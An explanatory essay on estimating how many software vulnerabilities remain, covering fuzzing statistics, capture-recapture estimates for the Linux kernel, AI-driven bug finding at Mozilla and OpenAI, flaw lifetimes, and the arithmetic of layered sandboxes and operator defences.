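Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist, borrowed a method from ecology, where researchers want to know how many species they have yet to see. In *STADS* (2018), each test input is a sample and each path through the program is a species. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, then gives the chance that the next input will find a new path:

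chance of something new ≈ paths seen exactly once ÷ inputs run

This is because any input the fuzzer has already run could have come last, and it would then have found a new path only if no other input had taken the same one. The share of inputs whose path no other input took therefore estimates how often a last input finds a new path.

In Böhme's example, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours and reached 447 paths exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore 447 ÷ 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. At nearly 1,500 inputs a second, that works out to one new path roughly every minute and a half. After a day, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 14 minutes.

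Few new paths contain a vulnerability, so Böhme treats the estimated chance that the next input finds a new path as an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a vulnerability. Even if that estimate is 0.8 in a million per input, another 12 hours of fuzzing could turn up about 50 new paths.

The limit also assumes that a new vulnerability always appears as a new path. But a race between two threads, or an error that depends on one rare value, can occur on a path the fuzzer has already taken a thousand times. It also assumes that the fuzzer draws all its inputs from the same pool, but AFL changes its pool every time it keeps an input.

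The estimate covers only bugs that this fuzzer's inputs can trigger and this oracle can detect. A fuzzer that triggered Copy Fail every day would have recorded each run as normal, and its estimate would have kept falling. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate describes the risk from an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similarly efficient or less efficient fuzzer. It doesn't include the risk from an attacker who reads the code.

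### Why each further bug costs more

If a fuzzer has stopped finding bugs, its operators can add machines. To study what that spending would achieve, Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and calculated how the results would have changed if the fuzzers had run faster.

Fuzzing on more machines finds the same bugs much sooner. With 512 machines instead of one, the average time to expose a set of known vulnerabilities would fall from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute. Finding additional bugs is harder, because each one requires multiplying the number of machines.

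Probability explains the difference. If one input in every *N* triggers a bug, the chance of finding it within *n* random inputs is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ. After a million inputs, a fuzzer has a 63% chance of having found a bug triggered by one input in a million, but only a 1% chance of having found one triggered by one input in 100 million. It must run 100 times as many inputs to find the second bug as reliably as the first. If a program has about the same number of bugs in each tenfold range of *N*, each tenfold increase in testing finds about the same number of new bugs.

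Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an imaginary case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs. Each bug required about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before, since 2.5⁵ is roughly 100. After Google fixes all five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

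This favors a defender who fuzzes on a large scale, because few attackers can afford many times Google's computing power. But the rule is only approximate. The evidence on vulnerabilities comes mostly from 25 programs with one known flaw each. In another set of tests, on six programs, returns fell even faster than the rule predicts in three of them. In a fourth, the XML library libxml2, coverage unexpectedly picked up again when the fuzzer ran for three months. A fuzzer that has stopped finding anything new may therefore find more if it keeps running.

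The rule also applies only to one fuzzer at a time, because a better method can find bugs that the old one would rarely reach. OpenAI's October run cost about 2.3 times as much as its July run. With diminishing returns, the July method would have found at most 2.3 times as many exploitable Linux flaws at that cost, but the new model found 5.7 times as many. A defender who has exhausted one method therefore can't assume that the remaining bugs will be as hard for an attacker to find.

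### Estimating a total from two searches

Ecologists who want to count the fish in a lake catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry marks. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works for two searches of the same code:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose one search finds 200 flaws and another finds 150, including 30 that the first also found. The second search therefore found 15% of the first search's flaws. If it also found 15% of all flaws, its 150 imply a total of 1,000. The two searches together found 320, so 680 remain.

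The method requires the code to stay the same between searches, someone to work out which reports describe the same flaw, and the searches to be independent. If both searches find the easy flaws, the large overlap makes the estimate too low. The estimate may be too high if a fuzzer and an AI agent are good at finding different kinds of flaw, since few of their findings will overlap.

For Linux, the obvious pair is OpenAI's October run and the work of everyone else. OpenAI's agents exploited 948 flaws, and up to 403 of these were also in public view: developers had fixed them, were preparing patches or were discussing them. The missing figure is how many exploitable flaws everyone else had found in the same 2.8 million lines, counted in the same way. The result depends heavily on it:

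| If others had found | Estimated total | Found by nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 1,200 | about 130 |
| 1,000 | about 2,400 | about 800 |
| 2,000 | about 4,700 | about 2,200 |

The overlap is uncertain too. Some of the fixes and discussions may have resulted from OpenAI's own reports, in which case fewer than 403 flaws were found independently and the totals should be higher. OpenAI's July and October runs would make another pair, but the published figures do not include how many of July's flaws the October run found again. Both runs also used the same harness, so they probably missed some of the same flaws.

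OpenAI could supply some of the missing data by checking the flaws it found against earlier reports and publishing how many match. Two companies could provide better data by searching the same version of the kernel separately and comparing their lists before anyone sent a patch.

### Can the supply run out?

In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, and the security analyst Dan Geer took up the question in a conference speech. Each fix noticeably reduces what is left for attackers if vulnerabilities are sparse, but makes little difference if they are dense. Geer suggested that the US government buy vulnerabilities for far more than anyone else would pay and then make them public, which would make sense only if the supply could run out.

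Researchers had already looked for signs that bugs were running out. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Eric Rescorla, 2005) examined how often people reported flaws in several operating systems as they aged, and found no clear evidence of a decline. *Milk or Wine* (Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, 2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and separated flaws in the original code from flaws in later additions. Reports of the original flaws became significantly less frequent over seven and a half years. Progress was slow, with half of those flaws lasting at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

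The two findings are compatible, because old code can become safer while the whole program does not, if developers keep adding new code. Even a real decline in reports could just mean that people have stopped looking as hard, as Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*

Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore measured how long flaws last, which they consider less sensitive to how hard people search. They estimated when developers had introduced 5,914 flaws with CVEs in 11 open-source projects. The average flaw lasted about four years before someone fixed it. The average for each project ranged from about two years in Chromium to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL.

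The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that results when every flaw has the same chance of discovery each year. The average lifetime was four years, which puts that chance at about 22%. At that rate, half of the flaws are found within 2.8 years, 8% last more than ten, and a ten-year-old flaw is as likely to be found in the next year as a new one. Böhme and Falk's results suggest that older flaws should be less likely to be found, since the flaws left over from a fuzzing campaign are the hard ones. The chance probably doesn't fall with age because each project has many searchers whose methods keep changing.

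Introducing fuzzers did not significantly reduce how long memory-related flaws lasted. That isn't strong evidence against fuzzing, because the data omit bugs that fuzzers catch too early to get a CVE. A more serious limitation is that the study could include only flaws already found. If a project also contains flaws that no one can yet detect, the true average lifetime is longer.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) suggests that whether a program's remaining flaws seem sparse or dense depends on who is searching. It models the rate of discovery as a power law, whose exponent describes how quickly new flaws become harder to find. The exponent was between 2 and 4 in experiments with simple fuzzers that lacked coverage guidance, and about 0.4 for participants in a bug bounty program. If the rate falls with time raised to that power, then after ten times as long, a fuzzer with an exponent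 of 2 finds flaws at 1% of its original rate, while the bounty hunters still find them at 40% of theirs. In the model, the fuzzer stops finding new flaws within months, while the bounty hunters are still finding them ten years later.

AI searches for vulnerabilities have revived the dispute. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested open-source software, so earlier testing had not found them all. Mozilla argued in April that AI could finally find all the vulnerabilities in Firefox.

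Mozilla bases its argument on what its engineers had seen. They knew of no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not, and an excellent human researcher could have found every flaw they had seen. Mozilla thinks such researchers will still be able to find any flaw that turns up, because people designed Firefox in parts that they could reason about. If so, there is a limit to what better models can discover. But if later models recognize flaws that no one would see today, a search that finds nothing in 2026 is weak evidence of what a search in 2028 would find.

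Fixes give a partial test of the claim. A monthly chart of Mozilla's that the developer Simon Willison describes covers the period up to April, and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports on a release at the end of October:

| Period | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 258 |
| January to March 2026 | 162 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Firefox 159, released October 27, 2026 | 167 |

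Of the 167 flaws, Mozilla rated 108 high-severity, and at least one allowed an escape from the sandbox. Half a year after the April claim, a single release fixed almost two-thirds as many flaws as were fixed in all of 2025. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81.

Still, 167 is only about half the 316 bugs that Mozilla's own searches contributed to Firefox 150 in April. This decline doesn't show in CVE counts, because Mozilla published those 316 bugs under three CVEs and now gives each bug its own (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). But Firefox switched to more frequent releases in September, so the monthly total has probably fallen by less than half.

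These figures could mean that the supply of bugs is large but shrinking. They could also mean that it has hardly shrunk and Mozilla searched less intensively, and Mozilla has not published how much effort went into each release. Its engineers wrote in May that they had not yet reached the end of the supply. The security company AISLE, which has a commercial interest in the answer, agrees that bugs are finite but believes that the supply is nowhere near exhausted. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each better tool exposes flaws that earlier tools could not find, which would explain why fuzzing never found all of OpenSSL's bugs.

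### New code brings new flaws

Even a complete search would rule out bugs only in the version of the code it examined. "While we’re getting better at fixing bugs, we’re also adding more bugs," Kees Cook, a Linux security developer, wrote on his codeblog in 2016. He found that kernel flaws had lasted about five years on average, about the same as a 2010 study had found.

If developers introduce flaws as fast as they fix them, the number hidden in the code at any time equals the number introduced each year multiplied by their average lifetime in years. A project that adds 100 flaws a year and takes an average of four years to find each one contains about 400. If better tools cut that average to six months, it contains about 50. Finding flaws faster can greatly reduce the number that remain, but not to zero while developers keep introducing new ones.

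The same formula gives a rough figure for Linux. The kernel had around 4,500 CVEs in 2024 and 2025, or 2,250 a year. With a lifetime of five years, more than 11,000 such flaws would be present at any time. Most would be harmless. Sultan Alsawaf's language models classed only nine of 481 kernel CVEs, or about 2%, as serious, and at that rate roughly 200 of the 11,000 would be serious. But OpenAI's agents exploited 948 flaws in 7% of the code. The comparison is loose because the two standards of seriousness differ, but the estimate of 200 is probably much too low, since its CVE counts and lifetimes reflect what people could find before 2026.

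Developers can also look for flaws before they accept new code. syzbot's pilot already fuzzes proposed kernel patches, and Mozilla plans to have AI scan changes as they enter Firefox. But checking every change thoroughly takes a lot of computing time. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several strategies for deciding where to fuzz more. The most efficient needed about 92 extra fuzzing sessions for each vulnerability it found, and another needed about 180.

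AI's effect on the balance will depend partly on whether AI also writes the code. Mozilla warns that AI-written software could become too complicated for people to understand, and that its bugs could grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla's argument that people can find Firefox's flaws would then no longer hold.

### The arithmetic of two layers

If no single boundary is free of flaws, designers can put one behind another. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of being able to cross each of two layers in a given year. If the layers fail independently, the chance of being able to cross both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

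Now suppose both layers depend on the same kernel, and a kernel flaw accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points in each. There is then a 4% chance that one flaw opens both layers. In the other 96% of cases, each layer still fails independently 6.25% of the time (0.06 ÷ 0.96), and both fail together about 0.4% of the time. The chance of crossing both is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0039, or about 4.4%. That is more than four times the 1% chance for fully independent layers, even though each layer still fails 10% of the time.

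Firecracker and its jailer both rely on the host's kernel, so a single flaw there, such as PwnEscape, can defeat both. gVisor's two layers are more independent, because a flaw in Linux is unlikely to exist in the same form in the Sentry.

Two copies of the same software also tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A microVM usually has a Linux kernel on each side of the boundary, so an attacker who needs to escalate privileges in the guest and then on the host may be able to use the same flaw both times, unless the filter on the host blocks it.

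Layers that share no code can still lose much of their value, because one attacker may get better at crossing all of them. If a new AI model raises the chance of crossing each layer fivefold, from 10% to 50%, the chance of crossing two independent layers rises 25-fold, from 1% to 25%. Something like this may have happened with browsers between July and September 2026, when OpenAI's models went from partial exploits to a complete chain.

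Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real system, so the arithmetic is useful mainly for comparing designs. A second layer adds the most protection if it has its own code, its own trusted computing base and, ideally, a different type of weakness.

### What operators can do

Some operators assume breach, which means they plan for the boundary to fail. They keep little of value in each compartment, give it few rights and watch for intruders. Browsers do this well by giving each site its own process. The precaution works even against undiscovered flaws, but it works much less well where many compartments depend on the same component. An attacker who controls a cloud host's kernel can reach the data of every customer on that host and switch off its monitoring software. Some attacks, such as Zenbleed, may leave nothing to detect.

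Shrinking the attack surface removes unknown flaws along with known ones. It makes the most sense when a feature is dangerous and few people need it. io_uring was involved in 60% of kernelCTF submissions in one year, so restricting it blocked most of the exploits Google was seeing. Nested virtualization, which Januscape and Zapscape exploited, is a similar candidate for restriction. But operators can't remove what their customers need, such as the network card that PwnEscape used.

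Faster patching makes sense whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, because most attackers don't need an unknown flaw if their target has left a known one open. Distributors have shipped urgent fixes within about a day. But attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 can use a Firefox patch to work out how to attack older versions. And many devices rarely or never receive updates, as Cook noted.

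Patching also depends on people who can judge reports. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's first search of Firefox took about five reports for each vulnerability that Mozilla accepted. If an expert needs between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking costs between $255 and $2,545 per vulnerability. The search might have added $227 to $909, although Anthropic has not published the actual figure. Cheaper models would reduce only part of the total cost, and these figures exclude writing and reviewing the fix.

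Verification is the only one of these approaches that can rule out whole classes of flaws in the code it covers. It is most attractive for a small program that rarely changes and that everything else depends on, such as a microkernel or the core of a hypervisor. AI is making proofs much less work to produce, so the range of suitable programs is growing. A proof still depends on the specification and on assumptions about hardware, and a mistake in either could go unnoticed for longer than an ordinary bug, because people are less likely to test code they believe to be proven.

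Finally, an operator can run untrusted code on a dedicated computer. The host then holds no other customer's data for an attacker to steal, either by breaking out of the virtual machine or through a shared-processor attack such as Zenbleed or VMScape. This is the easiest separation to reason about, and it suits a small number of especially dangerous or sensitive tasks. It is far too expensive for every web page or short-lived cloud program, because sharing machines keeps cloud computing cheap. Separate computers usually still share a network and the software that manages them. The 23-year-old overflow that Carlini found in Linux was exploitable over a network, so a kernel flaw can also let an attacker move from one machine to another.
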